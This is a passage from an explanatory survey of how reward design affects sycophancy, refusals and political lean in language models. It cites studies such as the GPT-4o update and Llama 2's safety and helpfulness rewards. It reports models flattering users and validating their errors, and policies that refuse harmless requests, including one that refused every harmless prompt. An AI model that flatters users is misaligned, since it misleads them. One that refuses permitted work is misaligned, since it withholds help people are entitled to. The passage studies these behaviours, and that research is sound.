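The sycophancy score was the percentage of comments that became more positive when the user liked the poem, minus the percentage that became more positive when the user disliked it. A policy that ignores the user's opinion scores about zero, and one that always follows it scores 100. For example, comments from Starling-LM, a related model, became more positive 70% of the time when the user liked the poem and 7% when the user disliked it, for a score of 63.

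The team then used each of two public reward models, UltraRM and Starling-RM, to pick the best of up to 32 comments from OpenChat-3.5. As the number of candidates increased, sycophancy rose with UltraRM but fell with Starling-RM.

The two reward models differ in several ways, so the cause is uncertain. UltraRM has 13 billion parameters and learned from both human and synthetic comparisons, while Starling-RM has 7 billion and learned only from synthetic ones. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling-RM's result may be due to the lack of direct human bias in its training data, or to the model being too small to learn to reward sycophancy effectively.

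Starling-RM also shows why best-of-N results can't replace training results. Its developers had used it to train Starling-LM from OpenChat-3.5 with reinforcement learning. Best-of-N with Starling-RM had made OpenChat-3.5's comments less sycophantic, but in a test on 100 poems, Starling-LM was slightly more sycophantic than OpenChat-3.5.

Papadatos and Freedman also changed the reward directly:

new reward = original reward − λ × sycophancy score

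The team trained a small classifier on about 400 labelled examples to score sycophancy from the reward model's internal activations. They set λ so that the penalty varied about three-quarters as much as the original reward. With the penalty, UltraRM reduced sycophancy instead of increasing it, and Starling-RM reduced it more than before.

In some of the training examples, agreement counted as sycophantic only if the user was wrong. This was meant to stop the classifier from penalising all agreement, a problem Fein and colleagues had with their correction. Comments on poems can't show whether this worked, because liking a poem is neither right nor wrong.

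### When the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers

Raters may prefer an answer that confirms a user's mistake because they like its supportive tone, even if they don't share the user's belief, or because they hold the same belief and think the answer is right. Shapira and colleagues point out that the second cause should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic reward models and policies than ratings by independent people.

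A made-up example shows how much the choice of raters could matter. Suppose one person in five holds a certain misconception and prefers answers that agree with it 80% of the time, while everyone else prefers those answers 30% of the time. If the users who state the misconception also rate the answers, the agreeing answer wins 80% of comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry reward model scores it about 1.4 points above the correcting answer. If the raters are a random sample of the population, the agreeing answer wins only 40% of comparisons, and the correcting answer scores about 0.4 points higher. Training on the first reward model would make a policy more sycophantic and training on the second would make it less so, even though both accurately reflect their raters' preferences.

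Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, Meta, 2026) provides some relevant evidence by comparing three sets of human preferences. An AI grader rated how strongly each answer supported the user's claims, and the team checked whether people preferred the more supportive answer. The last column covers only false claims about moral or interpersonal matters.

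| Dataset | Who chose between the answers | Preferred answer more supportive | Preferred answer less supportive | Difference | Difference on false moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

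If the conjecture is right, Chatbot Arena should show a strong preference for agreement, because people there vote on answers to their own prompts. The data show this for false moral claims, but over all claims, Anthropic's crowdworkers had a slightly stronger preference for supportive answers than Arena voters did. The three datasets also contain different prompts and answers, so the differences between them may have little to do with who wrote the prompt. A direct test would have the people who wrote the prompts and independent raters judge the same pairs of answers.

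Using independent raters is unlikely to remove the problem entirely, because the crowdworkers in Sharma's experiment sometimes chose the sycophantic answer even though they had not written the prompts.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that the preference for supportive answers was often strongest when the user's claim was valid, so much of it was a preference for justified agreement. A reward model trained on these data might still learn the simpler rule that agreement scores well, and apply it to users who are wrong. The team did not train one, so they could not check this.

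### Changing only the judge's instructions

The same team ran a controlled training experiment that used an AI judge instead of a reward model trained on comparisons. They started with 3,602 values that language models express in real conversations and selected 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus wrote a rubric for each value from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony still rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

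Each value had two rubrics, one that rewarded it and one that rewarded its opposite. The team trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO for 1,000 steps on each of the 40 rubrics, using the same starting policy and prompts each time. They then gave each trained policy more than 3,000 test messages and measured how often it supported a claim that it should have questioned or corrected.

For all 20 values, the policy trained to favour the value was more sycophantic than the one trained to favour its opposite. Sycophancy averaged 39.9% and 36.9% respectively, compared with 37.9% for a policy trained with a neutral judge. The difference was largest for supportiveness, at six percentage points. The average difference was 0.3 points after ten steps and was still growing when training ended, so a longer run might have produced a larger one.

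This is strong evidence that changing the reward alone can change how sycophantic a policy becomes. But the effect was small, given that the team had picked the values for their likely effect and compared each with its opposite. Rewarding these values added only about two points relative to the neutral judge. Among 20 randomly chosen values, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

### The GPT-4o update

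OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

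OpenAI published two explanations within a week of the rollback. The first, a brief post titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

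OpenAI gave no figures for the rewards or their weights, but the formula for combining rewards shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary reward scores correcting a user one point above agreeing, while the thumbs reward scores agreeing two points higher. If the policy agrees 30% of the time before training and β is 1, training on the primary reward alone lowers this to 14%. Adding the thumbs reward with a weight of 0.25 gives 21%, and with a weight of 0.75 it gives 41%. At the higher weight, training raises agreement above the original 30% even though the developer has not changed the primary reward.

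Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which covered maths, coding, chat and personality, had looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who were given the new model in A/B tests also seemed to like it.

The A/B tests were a poor check on this change because they measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal that OpenAI had just added to training. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them and then do well in a test based on those ratings.

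Experts at OpenAI also try out each new model by hand, and some reported that this one felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, this testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update because users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

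Reporting by the New York Times suggests that the warning was more specific. The newspaper's investigation, reprinted by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describes a candidate called HH that did best in the A/B tests. Four employees told the New York Times that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The technology news site The Decoder, summarising the same investigation, writes that the team responsible for the model's tone had found HH too sycophantic and that management approved it anyway to prioritise engagement. If so, OpenAI's testing had found the problem, but the company gave it too little weight.

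OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. It said behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch even if the A/B tests looked good. It was adding sycophancy tests to the release process, planned to offer some new models to volunteers first, and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would announce even subtle updates. In its first account, OpenAI promised to revise how it used feedback in training, to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

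### What OpenAI established about the cause

OpenAI is much less certain about what caused the sycophancy than about what it changed, what its tests showed and when it withdrew the update. It called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that each of the changes "may have played a part". It said the thumbs ratings had "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

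Neither account describes an experiment that separates these causes, such as repeating the training without the thumbs reward and comparing the two models. The rollback doesn't separate them either, because it reversed every change at once. The update is therefore good evidence that a company can release a sycophantic model despite extensive testing, but weaker evidence that the added reward made the model sycophantic.

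### A reward for heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Meta that provides part of the missing comparison. The team built a reward model that predicts whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot will react to an answer with a heart. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, changing only the weight on this reward. All three also had a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3.

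The team then gave each version at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on the heart reward | Change in heart reactions | Effect on other scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | Small drop in helpfulness, some drop in safety |
| 0.3 | +28% | Larger drop in helpfulness, similar drop in safety |

Users gave hearts to only about one message in a thousand, so even a 28% increase means very few more hearts. But the reward affected far more answers than the ones that received hearts. Han and colleagues read the answers and found the most visible change was a more "positive and bubbly" tone. Too much weight on the reward could also produce answers that repeatedly ended with "Bye! Sending Love!"

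Because only one weight differed, this experiment shows that a reward based on user reactions can change a model's personality. The team did not test whether the more cheerful versions agreed with false claims, and a cheerful answer can still correct a mistake, so the results do not establish that such a reward makes a model sycophantic.

The experiment also supports the concern about A/B tests. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's model, none of them trained directly on the heart reward, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in heart reactions in live tests. The team argues from this that the score should be checked before a release, but adds that it mainly captures a positive tone and so needs to be combined with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. A live test that counted only hearts would have the same limitation.

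### The goblin habit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a later and much less serious habit to a specific reward. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1's launch.

The first clue was that the habit was concentrated in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI then took answers written during training and compared those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other answers to the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with these creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. This is more direct evidence than either GPT-4o account offers, because it compares the scores of answers the model wrote.

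OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy personality was switched on. But as creature words became more common under that personality during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI infers that the habit had spread to answers given without the personality. It also found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Answers shaped by one reward can therefore become training examples for a later model, even if the developer no longer uses that reward.

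OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training. It never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions.

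## Refusals: rewards for safety and rewards for helpfulness

A language model can refuse a harmless request (wrongful refusal, which researchers often call over-refusal) or answer a harmful one (wrongful compliance). *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process. The user only wants to close a program, but the word "kill" makes the question resemble ones a model should refuse.

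Because training on one prompt also changes a policy's answers to similar ones, reducing one error often increases the other.

A single average hides this trade-off. Suppose two policies each receive 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. One refuses all the harmful requests and 20 of the harmless ones, while the other answers all the harmless requests and 20 of the harmful ones. Both behave correctly 90% of the time. Reward model accuracy has the same weakness. The safety accuracies that Ghazaryan and Dönmez measured don't distinguish between these two errors, and the safety domain of RewardBench 2 doesn't penalise wrongful refusal at all. The original *RewardBench* (2024) is more informative because it separates prompts that a model should answer from those it should refuse.

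Refusal counts are also an imperfect measure of safety. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) uses a detector that looks for typical refusal phrases in the first 400 characters of an answer. It could count an answer as a refusal even if the answer opened with an apology and then gave the dangerous instructions.

### Llama 2's two reward models

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because a single model may not do well on both. Raters followed different guidelines for the two kinds of comparison. Helpfulness comparisons still made up 10% of the safety model's training data, which made that model more accurate on pairs in which both answers were safe.

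On Meta's safety test set, the two reward models had almost the same accuracy, 64.5% for the safety model and 62.8% for the helpfulness model. But they could score the same answer very differently. An explanation of how Ponzi schemes work and how organisers set them up scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. A refusal to help a car dealer cheat customers scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety. The accuracies may be so close partly because only 18% of the pairs in Meta's safety data contained one safe and one unsafe answer, while in the rest both answers were safe or both were unsafe.

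Meta used a simple rule to decide which score counted in PPO:

- If Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw out unsafe answers, the reward was the safety score.
- If the answer's safety score was below 0.15, the reward was also the safety score.
- Otherwise, the reward was the helpfulness score.

On the safety test set, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe answers fell below it. Many unsafe answers to untagged prompts would therefore be rewarded only for helpfulness. A higher threshold would catch more unsafe answers, but also more safe ones.

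We can see the effect of moving the threshold by comparing the Ponzi explanation's real scores with hypothetical scores for a refusal of the same question: 0.95 for safety and 0.30 for helpfulness.

| | Explanation | Refusal | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score | 0.21 | 0.95 | |
| Helpfulness score | 0.98 | 0.30 | |
| Reward with a threshold of 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.30 | Explanation |
| Reward with a threshold of 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.30 | Refusal |
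| Reward if the prompt has a safety tag | 0.21 | 0.95 | Refusal |

Both reward models are the same in all three cases, but the policy would learn to explain Ponzi schemes in the first and to decline in the other two. (Meta also rescaled the rewards before training, which doesn't affect their order.) Oddly, at the higher threshold the rule compares the explanation's safety score with the refusal's helpfulness score, although the two scales measure different things. If the refusal had scored 0.20 for helpfulness, as the one about cars did, the explanation's reward would still have been higher by 0.01.

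No threshold can settle whether the Ponzi explanation in this example is unsafe. Meta counts it as unsafe and trains its models not to give such answers. Someone who thinks people should know how the fraud works would consider the refusal a mistake.

Meta also tested the effect of adding safety data. It trained six versions of the model on the same roughly 900,000 helpfulness examples and different amounts of safety data, from none to all of about 100,000 examples. With more safety data, the average safety score on risky prompts rose sharply, while the average helpfulness score stayed the same. Wrongful refusals became more common, but the average helpfulness score did not reflect this. Even with all the safety data, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts. Wrongful refusals were much more frequent on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had chosen because they sound dangerous,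 such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack. The experiment shows the effect of changing the mix of training data, but not of changing the reward model.

### Three rewards compared at OpenAI

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) compared three rewards for the same kind of policy at OpenAI. The first was a reward model trained only on judgements of helpfulness. For the second, they added comparisons from people who had spent months labelling answers under OpenAI's safety guidelines. The third combined the helpfulness model with a set of written rules.

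The rules consist of simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses" or "is judgmental". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the reward is

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + …

where each p is one of these probabilities and each w is a weight. The desired behaviour depends on the request, so refusing earns points on a request for malware and loses them on a harmless question. The team fitted the weights on artificial examples so that the ideal answer would beat each worse one by at least one point. Suppose the helpfulness model gives working malware a 3 and a polite refusal a 1. A weight of 3 on "refuses" would lift the refusal to 4, which is just enough.

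The team trained a large policy with PPO on each reward. Researchers then judged the policies' answers to 283 harmless and 70 harmful requests, without knowing which policy had written each answer. An automated grader checked answers to another 790 harmful requests from real conversations.

| Reward | Answers with disallowed content | Harmless requests refused | Combined score (F1) | Disallowed content on the 790 harmful requests |
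|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 95.8 | 30.7% |
| With human safety labels | 0.0% | 15.3% | 91.7 | 0.2% |
| With written rules | 2.7% | 3.0% | 97.1 | 4.0% |

The policy trained with human labels almost never complied with requests it should have refused, but it refused about one harmless request in seven. The policy trained with written rules made each error slightly more often than the best policy for that error, and far less often than the worst.

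The combined score is a kind of average of the two success rates. It ranks the helpfulness-only policy above the one trained with human labels, even though the helpfulness-only policy produced disallowed content for almost a third of the 790 harmful requests. Wrongful compliance looks rare in the first column because that column gives a share of all answers, and most of the requests in that test were harmless. A developer who cared mainly about preventing harm would reverse the ranking. General ability gives little reason to prefer any of the three policies, because they scored within about two points of each other on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

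This evidence comes from training, but the three policies also had different supervised fine-tuning, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. Further runs with smaller policies help to separate the two causes, and show that both mattered. When the policy had the fine-tuning designed for the rules but PPO used only the helpfulness reward, it was moderately safer than the helpfulness-only policy, but less safe than when PPO also used the rules. When the policy had only the helpfulness fine-tuning and PPO used the rules, it was safe but refused more harmless requests.

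The choice of judge also mattered. Mu and colleagues applied the same rules using language models of four sizes as judges, and the share of statements judged correctly ranged from 44% for the smallest to 94% for the largest. Policies trained with smaller judges were about as safe but refused more harmless requests, so a developer who measured only safety would not have noticed that the judge was weaker.

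### How a small share of labels produced a policy that always refused

The human-labelled reward model in the table was the team's second attempt. The policy trained on the first one had a perfect safety score but refused every harmless request in the evaluation.

Mu and colleagues traced the problem to the comparisons. They had asked raters to collect varied answers to each prompt, but had not said how often the bad answers to a harmless prompt should include a refusal. Only a third of the harmless prompts had one, and the data contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. Safety comparisons made up just 1% of the reward model's training data. They fixed the problem by replacing one of the weaker answers to each harmless prompt with a refusal.

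On harmless prompts, the first reward model scored refusals almost as high as helpful answers. According to the formula, a gap near zero should leave the refusal rate roughly unchanged. The pressure to refuse probably came from the harmful prompts and spread to the harmless ones, where the small difference in scores did little to counteract it.

Developers usually guard against this by including harmless prompts in safety training and rewarding useful answers to them. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) does this to keep the policy from refusing everything. This doesn't entirely remove the trade-off. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection used a judge that scores answers to both harmful and harmless tasks, but reinforcement learning still raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% and lowered compliance with harmless ones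 by 10.5%, relative to the model after supervised fine-tuning. A later training stage reversed about half of the increase in refusals and most of the drop in compliance.

### What a reward model learned from harmlessness labels

Mu's reward model learned something nobody had intended. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) offer a way to check what a dataset has taught a reward model before that model is used to train a policy. They compared two versions of a small reward model from OpenAssistant. Both were trained on three datasets covering summaries, web answers and instructions, but only the second was also trained on Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness.

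GPT-4 Turbo marked each answer for 19 features, such as whether it was harmless, helpful or eloquent. The team then estimated how many points each feature added to the score when the others stayed the same. Before training on Anthropic's data, a harmless answer scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one. Afterwards it scored 2.09 points higher. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

The reward model had clearly learned to reward harmlessness, but it still disagreed with many of the labels it had trained on.

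| Did the reward model agree with the human label? | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Both before and after training | 48% | 86% |
| Only after training | 26% | 74% |
| Only before training | 8% | 47% |
| Neither before nor after | 18% | 34% |

After training, the reward model preferred the rejected answer in 26% of pairs, including 8% in which it had previously preferred the chosen one. GPT-4 Turbo usually disagreed with the human labels on the same pairs, which suggests that some of the labels are noisy or mistaken, so the reward model had not necessarily failed to learn. GPT-4 Turbo also found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two answers in 73% of all pairs.

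Some of the disagreement looks like a fault in the reward model. Its agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71% when the team had a language model reword a sample of the answers. The reward model was more likely to switch to the rejected answer if the rewording had made that answer more positive in tone or the chosen one less positive.

Revel and colleagues trained no policy, so all of this is score evidence. It comes from one small reward model and one dataset.

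### Public reward models disagree about refusing

Developers who download a reward model also get its preferences about refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested five prominent reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard. For each request, the models scored a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, an offer of help with a safer topic, a partial answer with general information but no usable detail, and a full answer.

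On 440 requests that sound harmful, two of the five reward models, QRM-Gemma-2-27B and one from the Tulu project, ranked the full answer first whatever reason the user gave for asking. The other three ranked it lower. One of these three, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, starts from the same Gemma model as QRM-Gemma, so the difference between them can't come from the base model. This evidence again consists of reward model scores. All five reward models came from the same leaderboard, but Zheng and colleagues did not match them for accuracy.

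The reward models often scored the partial answer lowest of the four responses that withhold something. In an experiment with 480 participants, however, the partial answer provoked less than half as much negative reaction as a flat refusal.

Reward models shouldn't necessarily copy these preferences. Participants liked full answers best even when instructed to imagine that they had a malicious purpose. The partial answers in this study were also deliberately vague and withheld information without disclosing it, so a developer who wants a model to be open about what it won't do has a reason to score them lower.

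### Rewarding a safe part of the answer

OpenAI has since built a reward that favours giving partial help while being open about the refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. The company's earlier model o3 had learned to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. It gave full instructions when a user asked in technical language how to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but refused when the user asked for the same information more bluntly.

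The newer reward judges the answer instead of the request:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The safety and helpfulness scores both run from 0 to 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as safer alternatives or a clear explanation of why the model is declining. An answer that seriously breaks the safety policy gets a safety score of 0 and no reward, however useful it is. A refusal that offers no indirect help is safe but gets little reward.

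Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores reverses the result in the Ponzi example. Under Meta's actual threshold of 0.15, the full explanation scored much higher than the refusal. With multiplication, the explanation earns 0.98 × 0.21, or about 0.21, and the refusal earns 0.30 × 0.95, or about 0.29. If a third answer gave an overview without explaining how to set up the scheme, and scored 0.60 for helpfulness and 0.90 for safety, it would earn 0.54, more than either of the others.

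To test the method, OpenAI trained two otherwise similar models, one with the older refusal training and one with the new approach. Both models answered 2,000 real requests on topics related to illicit behaviour, and human reviewers compared the answers. The reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% of the older model's. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The share of clearly unsafe answers was a third lower for the new model. However, OpenAI's automated grader scored the new model slightly lower on safety for openly malicious requests in this category.

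This is evidence from training that a developer can reduce the conflict between the two errors by rewarding something other than full compliance or refusal. But the supervised fine-tuning also differed, with the new model seeing examples of partial help before reinforcement learning began, so the result can't be attributed to the reward alone.

### Changing only the safety reward model

*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the reward model. The team trained the same Mistral 7B model with the same helpfulness reward, multiplied by the score from one of three safety reward models: Llama Guard 3, which Meta built to detect unsafe content; an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B Instruct model acting as a judge; and the team's own CSRM. Each safety reward model received a written safety policy along with the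 answer, and the team repeated the experiment with policies suited to different organisations. The table gives the trained model's safety score, out of 1, followed by its helpfulness score.

| Safety reward model | Arab publisher | Film production | Public prosecutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.62 / 4.46 | 0.78 / 4.28 | 0.84 / 4.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.92 / 3.80 | 0.87 / 3.49 | 0.94 / 4.12 |
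| CSRM | 0.77 / 4.75 | 0.81 / 4.93 | 0.85 / 4.89 |

Under all three written policies, the Llama judge produced the safest and least helpful model. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge made the model too cautious, although they did not count wrongful refusals separately. Their own reward model gave the most helpful results, with middling safety. For the Arab publisher, changing the safety reward model moved the safety score by up to 0.29.

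Neither OpenAI study held the accuracy of its rewards equal, and Jiang and colleagues did not set out to do so. Two of their reward models were about equally accurate at judging which of two cases is safer. Across three sets of pairs, Llama Guard averaged 59.2% and the Llama judge 61.5%. The policies trained on these two models for the Arab publisher were the furthest apart in safety. But this comparison does not hold accuracy equal either, because the models differed widely at applying unfamiliar written rules, the skill this experiment depended on most. On a test of that skill, Llama Guard scored 0.13 out of 1 and the Llama judge 0.73.

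CSRM is meant to follow whatever safety policy the developer writes, so Jiang and colleagues tested what happens when the policy changes. CSRM marked 84% of answers that broke only one rule as unsafe. When they deleted that rule, it still marked about 72% unsafe. The figure fell to about 14% only when they replaced the rule with explicit permission. They attribute this to common safety norms that the reward model learned in training. A developer who wants to allow something therefore has to permit it explicitly in the policy, rather than just delete the rule against it.

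## Political opinions in reward models and in the models they train

Reward models also score political opinions, including opinions on questions with no agreed right answer. One study found that public reward models favour left-wing statements, while another found that they best match the survey answers of people in the American South. In a third, researchers trained three language models on rewards that treated political arguments differently. Researchers disagree about what such measurements mean, partly because a model's apparent politics can depend on how the questions are asked.

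### Matched statements from the left and the right

For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements. Each pair has a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. One pair consists of a call for more regulation of business to protect consumers and the environment, and a call for less regulation to promote innovation and growth.

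The team scored the statements with three public reward models: OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model, an OpenLLaMA model with 3 billion parameters, and UltraRM with 13 billion. All three gave the left-leaning statements a higher average score. The gap grew with model size, but the models also differ in training data and method, so size may not be the cause.

These reward models had learned from people's preferences, so the raters' politics could have influenced them. The team therefore trained new reward models only to prefer true answers to false ones. They started from Pythia language models of three sizes and used four datasets: science questions, facts from Wikipedia, questions that tend to draw out false answers, and simple facts and falsehoods written by AI. They removed the items about politics, which made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others.

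The new reward models still favoured the left in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset. The gap usually grew with model size. This is better evidence for an effect of size than the comparison of public models, because the new models of different sizes learned from the same data.

The lean varied by topic. Fulay and colleagues estimated a general gap and an adjustment for each topic, and the table adds the two. Positive numbers mean that left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different scales, so only numbers in the same column can be compared.

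| Topic | Three public reward models | Reward models trained on truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | +1.37 | +0.07 |
| Renewable energy | +0.86 | +0.11 |
| Labour unions | +0.67 | +0.23 |
| Death penalty | +0.48 | −0.15 |
| Immigration | +0.35 | +0.10 |
| Taxation | −0.13 | −0.03 |

The public models and the truthfulness models both slightly favoured the right on taxation. The public models favoured the left on the death penalty, while the truthfulness models favoured the right.

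The cause of the overall lean is unclear. False statements in the training data may by chance have shared wording with right-leaning ones, so that the reward models learned to give both lower scores. To test this, the team used the same data to train a much simpler model that looked only at sequences of up to three words. Its lean was similar to the reward models' on the AI-written facts but had no clear relationship to theirs on the other three datasets. Another possibility is that the base models had learned during pretraining which positions tend to go together.

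The tone of the political statements may also contribute. In one pair, the left-leaning statement says that clean energy will create jobs, while the right-leaning one says that subsidies distort the market and waste taxpayers' money. A reward model that gives higher scores to a positive tone would favour the first whatever its politics, and Revel and colleagues found that tone could change another reward model's choices. The simple word model would not detect this preference if it came from pretraining.

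Fulay and colleagues trained no policy, so all of this is score evidence.

### Whose survey answers reward models match

Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven public reward models with human respondents. One source of human answers was OpinionQA, which has 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, with the answers broken down by group. Yang scored every answer option with each reward model and turned the scores into percentages. With two options, a one-point lead becomes 73% against 27%, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Yang then rated how closely these percentages matched the shares of people who chose each option, from 0 (the worst possible match) to 1 (a perfect match).

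A second source, PRISM, contains feedback from people in many parts of the world on chatbot conversations. The match with PRISM respondents as a whole ranged from 0.73 for Beaver to 0.93 for a 7-billion-parameter Pythia model from OpenAssistant, with UltraRM at 0.89. The match varied more between the reward models Yang used than between the groups of people they were compared with.

Part of that difference may be unrelated to opinions, because the match also depends on how widely a reward model's scores are spread. Doubling all the scores would turn 73% into 88% without changing which option scores highest.

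The seven reward models had similar rankings of which groups they matched better, with an average correlation of 0.67 on OpinionQA. The correlation was 0.83 for groups defined by political party and 0.91 for income, but only 0.30 for ethnicity. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. They tended to match people with more extreme political views, on either side, less well.

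Yang and Fulay and colleagues measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the left lean that Fulay and colleagues found, even though both studies included UltraRM. Fulay and colleagues compared two opposing statements, while Yang compared whole distributions of answers, on subjects that included science and personal relationships. A reward model that spreads its percentages fairly evenly will match a group whose members disagree with each other better than one whose members mostly think alike. That could explain the poor match with people at the political extremes, although Yang did not test it.

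Yang also tried telling the reward models which group's views to represent. One kind of prompt gave a short biography, another said to answer as a member of the group, and a third included a survey question about the group with its answer filled in. The effects were small, at 0.06 to 0.15 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and most reward models matched the group better without the prompt.

A likely reason is that these reward models had learned to judge answers, not to adopt the views of a person described in the prompt. But prompts can change what a reward model favours: in an experiment by Sharma and colleagues, a short exchange about truthfulness made the Claude 2 reward model select less sycophantic answers. Yang's reward models were small and mostly dated from 2023, so newer ones might respond better to prompts.

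The prompts also affected stereotyping unpredictably, making Beaver and another reward model, LLM-Blender, more likely to give their highest score to a stereotype and a DeBERTa model less likely to. Even without these prompts, the reward models differed on questions such as which of two men planted a bomb, where the text sometimes gives no evidence. Beaver never gave its highest score to the option that the answer was unknown, while the two Pythia models tended to choose that option.

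### A reward with adjustable political weights

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues provide the main evidence from training. Their reward is a weighted sum of scores on rubric items taken from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, so they could change the reward's politics by changing two weights.

Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the items, each with a definition, a scoring scale and notes for the grader. An early version had a single item for political balance, which Gaebler and colleagues replaced with two, one for how fully an answer develops left-leaning arguments and one for how fully it develops right-leaning arguments. With two scores, a developer can tell an answer that argues both sides from one that argues neither, and can reward one side more than the other.

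To set the starting weights, the team had each language model rank answers by how well they matched the constitution. They then fitted the weights so that the weighted sum predicted these rankings, using an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that handles more than two answers. The same language model also scored the rubric items, and the team later trained it.

The team then changed the politics of the reward with

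new reward = starting reward + (k / 2) × σ × (conservative score − liberal score)

where σ is the standard deviation of the starting reward across the political answers, and k sets the strength and direction of the change. A positive k rewards conservative arguments and penalises liberal ones by the same amount. An answer that develops both sides equally keeps its original reward.

To see how this affects the choice, suppose σ is 1 and a question has three possible answers. The left-leaning answer scores 3 for liberal arguments and 1 for conservative ones, the right-leaning answer scores the reverse, and the balanced answer scores 2 for each.

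| Value of k | Left-leaning answer | Balanced answer | Right-leaning answer | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 3.0 | Left-leaning |
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | Balanced |
| 1 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 | Balanced |
| 3 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 7.0 | Right-leaning |

The selected answer to any one question stays the same until k is large enough to change it, but the mix of selected answers across many questions changes more gradually.

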